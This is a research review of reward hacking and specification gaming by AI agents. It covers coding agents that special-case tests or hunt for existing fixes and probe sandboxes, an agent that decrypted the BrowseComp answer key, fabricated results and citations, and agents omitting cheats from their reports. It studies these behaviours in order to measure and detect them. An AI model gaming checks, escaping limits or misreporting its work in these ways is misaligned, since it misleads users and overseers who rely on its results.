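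The final agent's prompts also contain a standing reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. This closely resembles the warning that Prasad and colleagues tested, which had a small effect on average but lowered GPT-5.4's hacking rate by 24 points. Another change lowered the scores of versions that stood out from the other top candidates, to avoid picking a lucky result. It can't be the cause, because the rule never changed which version the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on other benchmarks.

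The experiment shows that a high hacking rate isn't a fixed property of the model or the tasks, but it tested only one budget, so it can't show whether the redesigned agent would still hack less after 100 steps. How AIDE² chose among rewrites may have mattered as much as any single change. About a quarter of the rewrites it scored and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a system that selected on that score would have kept them.

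## Coding agents that look for an existing solution

Codex could replace its compiler with a lookup table because the machine already had a working compiler to take answers from. An agent that repairs bugs may even have access to the official fix, because benchmark designers usually take repair tasks from open-source projects whose developers have since fixed the bug. If the agent's copy of the project still contains later versions, the agent can find that fix and submit it.

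A copied fix is probably correct, so it may satisfy a user who only wants working software, but it is an exploit when the goal is to measure whether a model can repair software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites a report by the coding-tool company Cursor that one leading model recovered the existing fix in most of its successful runs.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui studied what agents do when there is no existing solution to find. Nine models attempted 20 repair tasks from the Linux kernel, the media software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Each model tried each task three times, for 540 runs. Gui removed later versions from the projects' histories and blocked the network. The agents could read the code but not change it, and they had to propose a fix.

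Gui sorts attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, the agent looks for later versions of the project in its version history or online. At the next, it searches the version-control system's internal storage for material that the ordinary history doesn't show. At the highest, it searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy or hidden tests, or probes the limits of its sandbox. Gui doesn't count routine browsing of the history or fixes that the model remembers from training.

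Nearly every model made such attempts, but some made far more than others. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, the two MiniMax models each made at least one attempt on nine tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash each did so on six, and GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash each did so on four. Kimi K2.7 Code's only flagged action on those ten tasks was to look up installed packages for a task about the build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. That was also the only kind of action flagged for Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline model, across all 20 tasks. These counts combine three runs per task, so they don't show how often a single run included an attempt.

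The agents typically began by working on the problem themselves and looked for an existing solution when they stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was planning a fix for a timing bug in Linux when it recognized the setup as a benchmark and guessed that the fix might still be in the project's history. It searched the history, tried the network and searched the disk, then gave up and settled on its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that an official fix existed for a bug in a video decoder and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a fix by analysing the code. Neither run produced a false success, because neither agent obtained a fix to copy.

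More models tried to find an existing solution on harder tasks. The only two tasks where none tried were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label for an image format. But Gui measured difficulty by how much the score varied between runs, so a task that every run failed would not count as hard. Gui also chose the 20 tasks because they were hard enough to trigger this behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in everyday programming. The agents couldn't test their fixes, and agents that could might search less.

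Gui didn't vary the inference-time budget. If agents look for an existing solution only after they get stuck solving the task honestly, a larger budget could make the search more likely, because a short run might end before it begins. But a larger budget also gives agents more time to solve the task themselves, which would remove the reason to search. The traces don't show which effect is larger.

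### Experiments that change the budget

One experiment, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), did vary the number of attempts. It altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct program could pass. One version changed the expected result of a single test, and the other added a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could see the tests and had instructions to follow the task description and report flawed tests, so any program that passed counted as cheating.

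On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. On the original tasks, it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. Suppose that a tenth of 1,000 tasks have contradictory tests and that every pass on the others is honest. The results would then be:

| Outcome | One submission | Up to ten submissions |
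| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 720 | 747 |
| Failed openly | 247 | 215 |
| Passed by cheating | 33 | 38 |
| Cheats as a share of failures | 12% | 15% |

In this example, cheats become more frequent and make up a larger share of failures. Nothing selects among runs, so the increase comes from what happens within them. The increase is small, though. If every submission had an independent 33% chance of being a cheat that passed, 98% of runs with ten submissions would include at least one. Most agents that don't cheat at first evidently don't start after more failures.

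In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and exploited this by fabricating a summary of the missing article.

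All six models exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort meant 16,000 reasoning tokens and low effort meant 2,480. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, all six would show an increase about once in 64 times. But for three of the models, the error bars at the two effort levels overlap, and every model exploited at least one setting less often at high effort. When an agent could meet its sales quota by recording an invalid sale, more reasoning made the Claude models less likely to do so and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely.

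The two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often without reasoning as with the large budget. As with factual questions, the first stretch of thinking may have a different effect from later ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that reasoning could let a model reconsider an impulsive exploit but could also help it plan a deliberate one.

### Whether being stuck triggers cheating

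If agents cheat because they are stuck, a model's internal activity might reflect how badly the task is going. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in three open models. They used everyday stories, none involving hacking, to find a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, activity in this direction increased over the turns before an exploit.

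Subtracting a moderate amount of this activity made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, which is evidence that the signal contributes to cheating in that model. Subtracting more made the model interpret failing tests as passing. It could then unknowingly report a false success instead of deliberately cheating, which is no safer for a user. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished runs with exploits from honest successes but not from honest failures, so it may indicate only that the agent is failing, without determining how the agent responds.

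Prasad and colleagues' data-prediction tasks also suggest that agents take shortcuts when honest work is unlikely to score well. The rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data makes it easier to find a real pattern, so the honest approach earns a better score. Hacking did not fall in one task, where an agent can look up a device's past values, and the researchers suggest that this shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score. Dataset size isn't an inference-time budget, though, and the agents' time limits did not show whether longer runs lead to more hacking.

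*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) provides the best evidence against stalling as a trigger, using the contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 attempts at impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. All of these cheats occurred on tasks with a single altered test. The models added a special case to the program to return the wrong result that the test required.

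The main experiment's 55 cheats, including some from runs with a warning, came early, with the median at the fourth of 30 possible turns. In 16 cases, the model wrote the special case into its first program, before running any test. Ghosh compared the number of consecutive failed test runs before each cheat with the streaks in runs without cheating. A randomly chosen cheat had the longer streak 52% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. The uncertainty range is 41% to 62%, so a modest effect is still possible.

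Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard tasks. Difficulty has a different effect in this experiment than in Gui's, which explains the apparent contradiction between their results. No honest program can pass an impossible task, so making the task harder mainly makes it harder to cheat. In Gui's tasks, greater difficulty makes honest work more likely to fail.

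A possible explanation for all these results is that an agent turns to an exploit when it concludes that honest work won't succeed. If a test plainly contradicts the task description, the agent can reach that conclusion on its first reading. With a timing bug in Linux, reaching it may take many turns. The effect of a larger budget would then depend on how long the agent takes to discover the obstacle.

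To test this, researchers could give agents two versions of the same task, one with an obvious obstacle and one with a hidden obstacle, and vary the turn limit in both. They would need a reliable record of when agents use exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a suitable method where software around the task plants known exploits and automatically detects their use.

### Very long runs

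The *SWE-Marathon* benchmark shows how often agents try exploits when they have hours to work. It has 20 programming projects, such as rewriting a large system in another language, with time limits of two to ten hours. Its developers audited 1,300 runs by 13 combinations of model and agent software. In 13.8% of runs, the agent did something that looked like the start of an exploit, such as probing the scoring system. In 132 runs (10.2%), the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks.

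The benchmark's defences caught all 132 exploits, so none received credit and, in this data, exploits were visible as failures. This is reassuring about the defences, but the audit could find only exploits that left a trace. An exploit that escaped both the audit and the defences would be counted as an honest success.

The rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 in one of 200. All three had the same tasks and time limits, so a long run isn't enough to make an agent cheat.

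Token counts don't suggest that longer runs cause reward hacking either. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per run with OpenAI's Codex software and 0.4 million with Terminus 2, a simpler open-source agent. But in a smaller set of failures that the researchers classified, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures with Codex and 57% (24 of 42) with Terminus 2. This comparison can't show that a smaller budget causes more hacking, because the two programs differ in many other ways and an agent that finds an exploit may stop early.

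Longer runs were not more successful either. When the researchers ranked runs of the same task by token use, the shortest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the longest fifth 8.3%. Run length varied naturally, as it did with long answers to logic puzzles, and struggling agents tend to use more tokens.

### Training, persistence or unclear instructions

Gui argues that searching for the answer is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. Companies often train coding models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their programs pass tests. If copying an existing fix earned the reward, training would have reinforced copying. All the models in Gui's study used the same tools and instructions, so the large differences between them probably come from training.

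That doesn't establish which part of the training was responsible. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning included a description of how benchmarks store their tasks, but the model could have learned this from text about benchmarks. Gui had no access to the models' training environments.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing four open models before and after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate was 32% to 170% higher after this training. The average increase was about 300% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that training on code teaches exploits specific to code. But some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough to cheat, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned exploits or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

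In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models themselves, first on documents that described weaknesses in a testing system, then by rewarding the models for passing tests in that system. All four learned to exploit the weaknesses, although the instructions in the second stage didn't mention them. This shows that Gui's explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for the commercial models' behavior.

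Persistence may also contribute, since an agent told to finish a task, with no acceptable way to give up, may try anything that remains. Prasad and colleagues told their agents never to stop and to "think harder" if they ran out of ideas. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated much less when they could stop and ask for human help. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. This suggests that the cheating was not only a habit from training, because offering a way out should have little effect on a habit.

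Unclear instructions explain some cases too. A developer who asks for a bug fix might be glad if the agent finds an existing one, and Gui's description of the instructions mentions no rule against looking. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found in *Shortcutting the Fix* that telling three open models to build original solutions sharply reduced copying and had little effect on how well they solved problems. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the description and pass all the tests, an impossible task. The rate was 1% with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test.

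Adding a single sentence had a similar effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without one, the model cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. A sentence telling it not to write special cases for tests reduced this to 1, and a sentence saying that the session was recorded reduced it to 6. Success on the original tasks hardly changed. Sonnet may have become more honest because it expected someone to check, or because the sentence made clear what the user wanted. When Ghosh added a tool and falsely told the model that nobody recorded its use, the model didn't shift its cheating to that tool, which makes the first explanation less likely.

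Clearer instructions don't always work. In METR's 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3, telling the model not to cheat on one optimization task had almost no effect, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. There were still exploits in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as help for scientists with real-world consequences. The warning in Prasad and colleagues' study also did little.

In METR's tests, how often the model cheated also depended heavily on the task. The same model cheated in only 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a set of software tasks, but in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR suggests that agents cheated more on RE-Bench because they could see all of the scoring code, though those tasks may also have been harder.

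These explanations are compatible. Training could give a model the habit of looking for an exploit, while its instructions and whether it has a way to stop could determine how often it acts on that habit. This would also explain why larger budgets have mixed effects, since extra time matters only when an agent is inclined to cheat and has no better option.

### What agents tell the user

What an agent reports partly determines whether its cheat misleads anyone. If a program passes only because it returns a fixed result for one test, a user who is told this knows that the task is unfinished, while a user who is told only that all the tests pass may think it is finished.

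After each run, the software asked Ghosh's agents for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cheats, the report mentioned the special case. Before that request, Sonnet had mentioned it in none of 47 cheats, Opus in none of 5, and Haiku in 2 of 3. Sonnet and Opus wrote almost nothing to the user during these runs, so they mostly omitted the special case rather than making a false claim about it. The request invited disclosure, so an agent writing an ordinary summary might leave more out.

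METR found that o3 usually described its exploits plainly as it worked. When asked whether one such plan followed the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. The models that Hu and colleagues trained were much less open in their reasoning. When the two Qwen models submitted a hack, their reasoning omitted it or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did this nearly 100% of the time, although the training did not reward concealment.

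Models may sometimes make up reasons for code they wrote to pass a test. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use new option names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and explained that this preserved "backward compatibility" with older programs. The explanation convinced another model that was checking for cheating. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus had made up a reason to pass the test or had misunderstood the task. Running the same task with the original test would help, because a model that was really trying to support older programs should still give the outdated name priority.

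*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that agents often explicitly justified exploits in their reasoning, without treating them as breaking any rule. An agent that sees nothing wrong with a shortcut has no reason to hide it or mention it.

False reports can also disappear as a run continues. In another of Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet had to write a report on each of 40 impossible tasks. In five runs, its first command wrote both the program and a report saying the tests had passed, though it had not yet run any. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before finishing. If those runs had ended after the first command, the false reports would have remained.

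## Web research agents that find the answer key

A web research agent answers questions by searching the internet and reading pages. The benchmarks that companies use to test these agents are also online, so an agent can come across the answers or go looking for them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key.

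Anthropic ran BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about information that is hard to find online, with a single agent and with several. In the multi-agent setup, an orchestrator with no search tools gave work to subagents, which searched and read pages. This system scored 86.81%, but a later check found that 11 of its correct answers came from benchmark material. In nine cases, the agents had found answers that had leaked onto the web. In the other two, the model deliberately looked for the answer key.

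### From searching to suspicion

Both cases began as ordinary research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*. In one, the agents processed about 30 million tokens and searched dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, Opus began analyzing the question itself, which was so specific that it looked contrived. The model considered whether it came from an exam or a benchmark, or was an unanswerable question meant to test whether an AI would admit that it couldn't find the answer.

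Opus then went through known benchmarks. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent subagents to look for BrowseComp. BrowseComp's developers had encrypted the answers, but both the encrypted answers and the means of decrypting them were public. Opus found both and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one case it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

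*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a short news digest, reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. If this is the run that processed 30 million tokens before changing its approach, it used about three-quarters of its tokens on legitimate searching. A budget under 30 million tokens would have run out before that change, and the run would have ended as an ordinary failure.

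Opus looked for the answer key in the same way on 16 other questions and failed, usually because it couldn't open or read the file. In four of these, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer, so the failure was visible.

### One agent or several

Anthropic reported a rate of unintended solutions of 0.24% with one agent and 0.87% with several. The second rate is 3.7 times the first, but the rates are based on only 3 and 11 cases. If both setups were equally prone to such solutions, 14 cases on 14 different questions would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if the single agent's three questions were among the multi-agent system's 11. Eight questions would then have had unintended solutions only with several agents, and none only with one agent, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

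However, the two counts may not measure the same thing. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the three single-agent cases as "additional" ones that an earlier check had missed, so the three exclude any cases that check caught. The changelog doesn't describe the 11 cases this way.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, reports the same kind of recheck, with almost no difference between the setups.

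| Model and setup | Cases flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 8 were right again | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and reran them; 5 were right again | 82.62% | 82.07% |

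Across the two models, there were 12 cases with one agent and 22 with several. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence that several agents are more prone to this is weak.

Even a real difference wouldn't show whether the number of agents or the amount of computation caused it, because more agents can use more tokens. Anthropic limited the single Opus agent to 10 million tokens in total, a quarter of what the longest reported run used. More agents also run more searches, and each search is another chance to find a leaked answer.

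Anthropic could have separated these explanations using its single-agent runs, in which accuracy rose as the token limit increased from 1 million to 10 million. Counting the unintended solutions at each limit would show the effect of the budget with the number of agents held constant, but Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

The corrections to the scores were small. The multi-agent Opus system lost 0.24 points, because it solved 8 of the 11 flagged questions again without the leaks. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did for the single agent, the score would have fallen to 85.94%. The effect on the mix of errors was somewhat larger. If the flagged answers are counted as failures, they make up 1.5% of the single agent's failures and 6% of the multi-agent system's, partly because the multi-agent system had fewer ordinary failures.

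### Whether this was an alignment failure

Anthropic doesn't regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. That defence is reasonable, and it also applies to a coding agent that finds an existing fix. Opus used public material, and at least once it checked what it had found.

But by the time Opus looked for the key, it had concluded that the question was probably a test. Copying the answers defeats the purpose of a search test, whether or not the instructions forbid it, and the developers had encrypted the answers to prevent copying. In its changelog, Anthropic calls the software that flagged these cases a "cheating detection pipeline". Relying on the absence of a rule is also risky for agents in general, since no instructions can list everything a user would object to. Anthropic acknowledges that the case raises concerns about how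 far a model might go to complete a task.

Obtaining the key was an exploit, but whether it was also misaligned depends on what the model would have done if it had known the key was off limits. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the 18 questions with one added sentence forbidding benchmark material. A similar sentence nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating on impossible coding tasks. If Opus still went after the key, its behaviour could no longer be excused on the grounds that nobody had forbidden it.

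### How much leaked answers matter

Agents can find a test's answers without suspecting that they are being tested. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the pages that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited while answering 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have raised its score much.

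Leaks help more when the agent doesn't already know the answer. Wang and colleagues followed another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, turn by turn. On MedQA, its provisional answer was right in 8% of cases just before it retrieved a leaked answer and in 90% just after. The researchers counted a turn with no prediction as incorrect, so some of the wrong answers were blanks.

They also report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, but this figure is hard to attribute to leaked answers. The figure seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the subset for which its searches returned no benchmark-related sites. It retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could raise its score by at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions in the full set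 and that subset.

BrowseComp's answers are fixed, so the benchmark has become less reliable as more of them leak. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) treats the benchmark as compromised and proposes a replacement with 800 questions generated from the live web.

### Reasoning effort and shortcuts

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Higher effort didn't improve accuracy in 21 of them.

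The abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but those 21 runs include ties. Accuracy improved in the other 15, which is fairly close to what chance would produce if effort made no difference. For the three Claude models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about large budgets.

Newer results are more favourable to higher effort. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna at five effort levels on 22 benchmarks involving images, and raising effort improved the average score of every method it compared. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 both completed more tasks at higher effort.

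Even when more effort raises an agent's average score, the agent can fail tasks it solved with less. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared which tasks agents solved at each effort level. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Some of these reversals may be random variation between runs.

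Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model look for shortcuts in 1,634 run logs from three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they identified eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the restaurant closest to a park, among those open late on Wednesdays. It found the question in a public dataset with the answer "McDonald's", noted that the dataset seemed to be a test for AI systems, and then searched for evidence that McDonald's was right. Opus did much the same in one of its two cases, although it had to identify the benchmark first.

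In another case, Kapoor and colleagues write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the result and continued without it. But in the log excerpt they print, the model wrote that the page contained the question but not the answer, so it may have missed the answer rather than chosen not to use it.

Other agents made up results. In CORE-Bench, an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report the output. When DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a script to work, it edited the file to include numbers with no source. At low effort, o4-mini failed to run a simulation comparing two methods of scheduling computer jobs, so it guessed which used more energy from how such methods typically behave. It called this a best guess in a code comment but printed only the method's name as its answer. On AssistantBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found snowfall data for only some years of a ten-year period and presented its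 estimate as covering all ten.

In the two CORE-Bench examples, the agent made up a result only after failing to do the work. That fits the pattern of agents turning to shortcuts when they can't make progress honestly, but Kapoor and colleagues don't break the shortcuts down by reasoning effort, and their examples come from both low and high settings.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Research agents can also invent their sources. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited a system for counting bus passengers from video, with a link that led nowhere. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) put 19% of the failures it classified under "strategic content fabrication", though that label alone doesn't establish a motive.

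A link to a real page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim is much harder to catch than a dead link, because the reader has to open the page and look for the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens as an agent searches more. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls per report, then had a language model compare each cited claim with its source.

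| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Opus 4.6, claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

At every tool-call limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the sources were relevant. With two tool calls, every link worked and every source was relevant, so all the unsupported claims already had a plausible-looking citation. More searching therefore made hidden citation errors more frequent rather than turning visible errors into hidden ones. This result is closer to the stronger claim about larger budgets.

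Several features of the study could exaggerate the decline. The judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so a failed claim isn't necessarily false or invented. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If agents that search more write more sentences per citation, more of those sentences will fail even if the agents are equally careful. The paper doesn't report how many claims each percentage is based on, and the figures for two tool calls could be based on very few. But both models decline fairly steadily across the seven limits, so one unlucky measurement can't explain the trend.

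Some unsupported claims may be true but cite the wrong page. In multi-agent systems, information passes through several agents before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors to the agents that introduced them. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem shifted from hallucination in the shallower agents to citation errors in the orchestrator. The system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that early hallucinations spread to later steps.

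Researchers could separate fabrication from misattribution by comparing each unsupported claim with everything the agent read. If another page supports the claim, the agent cited the wrong source. If none does, the agent either made the claim up or drew on what it learned in training. Repeating this at each search limit would show which error becomes more common as the limit rises.

### Questions that have no answer

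More searching can also make an agent less likely to decline a question it can't answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, used 1,188 questions, half of which were unanswerable (for example, how many eggs tigers lay). They varied o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 rounds of searching. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. On unanswerable questions, it declined to answer less often as the limit rose.

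Adding search also made abstention less common on average across nine models, but more than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Among the other eight, the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high had even less effect, reducing correct abstentions from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

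This is probably because web pages mostly record what people know. A search about an unanswerable question still returns pages on the topic, and few of them state that the question has no answer. Six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved evidence indicated that a question was unanswerable, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer.

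Unlike a model that guesses a date without web access, an agent can be misled by real pages and cite a genuine source for an answer that doesn't exist. Simple prompting helped more than adding documents that explained why questions had no answer. When Xie and colleagues included examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt, the six models' average rate of correct abstention rose from 50% to 63%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 2 points.

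## How evaluations can report the kinds of error

Xie and colleagues counted correct answers and appropriate abstentions separately at each search limit, which showed that one rose as the other fell. Most evaluations report only a single score per model, which combines every kind of failure. Even a published rate of cheating or fabrication can be hard to use if its denominator is unclear, as with the 57.8% figure for GPU kernels.

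### A reporting procedure

To compare kinds of error across inference-time budgets, evaluators can follow four steps:

1. Define the error categories before running anything, with written rules for borderline cases.
2. Run the same tasks at three or more budgets, with the same model, prompt and grading rules.
3. Audit a random sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted and another of those it rejected.
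4. Publish how often each kind of error occurred per task attempted, and its share of all failures.

In the first step, each output needs one label for the verifier's result and another for how the model produced the work. The labeling rules should also consider what the model told the user. A pilot study by Ghosh labeled nine of a small model's runs as false claims of success when it based the label only on the model's actions, but in all nine the model had edited a test that contradicted another test and disclosed the edit in its report.

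Evaluators who choose categories after seeing the results can pick the ones that make the findings most compelling. To prevent this, Ghosh registered the prompts, rules and code in advance, and the software blocked paid runs if any of them had changed. Registered rules can still be faulty. In one pilot, Ghosh planned to propose a larger study if any run tampered with the record or at least three made false claims of success. The scoring software found no tampering and two false claims. After Ghosh fixed two bugs, it found five false claims. Ghosh reported the original outcome as the result and the corrected one as a later analysis, so readers can judge both.

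Testing three budgets is better than testing two because the first stretch of thinking can have the opposite effect to later ones, as it did for GPT-5 mini on factual questions. Reporting the share of each kind of error on the tasks that the system failed at every budget also helps, because the tasks left unsolved at a large budget are usually harder.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 tasks, with two possible outcomes at the high budget. It counts an exploit as a failure even if the output is correct.

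| Outcome | Low budget | High budget, case A | High budget, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| Abstained or failed openly | 430 | 160 | 230 |
| Ordinary wrong work that the verifier accepted | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fabricated or exploited | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| All failures | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Fabricated or exploited, as a share of failures | 6% | 33% | 10% |
| Fabricated or exploited, as a share of tasks | 3% | 10% | 3% |

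The error rate falls from 50% to 30% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The share of failures that involve fabrication or exploits rises in both, so it would suggest a problem in either case. Only the last row shows that fabrication and exploits became more than three times as common per task in case A but no more common in case B.

### Auditing accepted and rejected outputs

Suppose the verifier in case A accepted 800 outputs and rejected 200, and all the rejected outputs were wrong. Auditors read 200 of the accepted outputs and find 25 failures, 15 of them fabricated or exploited. They also read 100 of the rejected outputs and find 20 that are fabricated or exploited.

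Each accepted output in the sample represents four outputs, and each rejected one represents two. The estimated number of fabricated or exploited outputs is therefore 15 × 4 + 20 × 2 = 100, and the estimated number of failures is 25 × 4 + 200 = 300. This gives the correct share of 33%. Auditing only accepted outputs would give 60%, auditing only rejected outputs would give 20%, and pooling the two samples without weighting would give 28%.

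These estimates are uncertain. The 15 cases among the audited accepted outputs imply 60 among all 800, but the true number could reasonably be from about 40 to 90.

The number of failures to audit depends on the size of the change that evaluators want to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of failures of some kind at the two budgets, and let p̄ be their average. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of failures needed at each budget is

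n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

For a rise from 10% to 20%, this gives 199, so evaluators should plan to classify about 200 failures per budget. Case A's rise from 6% to 33% requires only about 32, but case B's rise from 6% to 10% requires about 720, which is more failures than the invented benchmark has at either budget. Auditing every failure would still give the exact shares for these 1,000 tasks, but it couldn't reliably show that a similar shift would occur on other tasks.

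Auditors who drew outputs at random from the high-budget run, where 30% are failures, would need to read about 667 outputs to find 200 failures. The formula also assumes that the failures are independent, so five failed runs of one task provide less information than five failures on different tasks.

Rates per task are easier to compare because every task appears at both budgets, so evaluators can count how many tasks changed category. Ghosh used this method to measure the effect of telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 that an AI would review its work. The model cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks when it wasn't told this, and on 8 of the same 60 when it was. Fifteen tasks changed from cheating to not cheating and one changed the other way. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments.

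### What each method misses

| Method | What it can miss |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Exploits that fail the visible tests too, or that accompany a correct program |
| Audit of the finished work | Actions that the agent reversed before finishing |
| Audit of the full record | Exploits that leave no trace, and subtle ones that the auditor misjudges |
| Scores with exploits counted both ways | Exploits that nobody identified, and those that earned no credit |
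| Penalties for wrong answers | Whether a wrong answer came with fabricated support |

In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), three coding agents attempted 154 hard contest problems. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers hid up to ten other tests per problem. Ideally, an agent that games the visible tests will pass them and fail the hidden ones. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured relies on the same principle.

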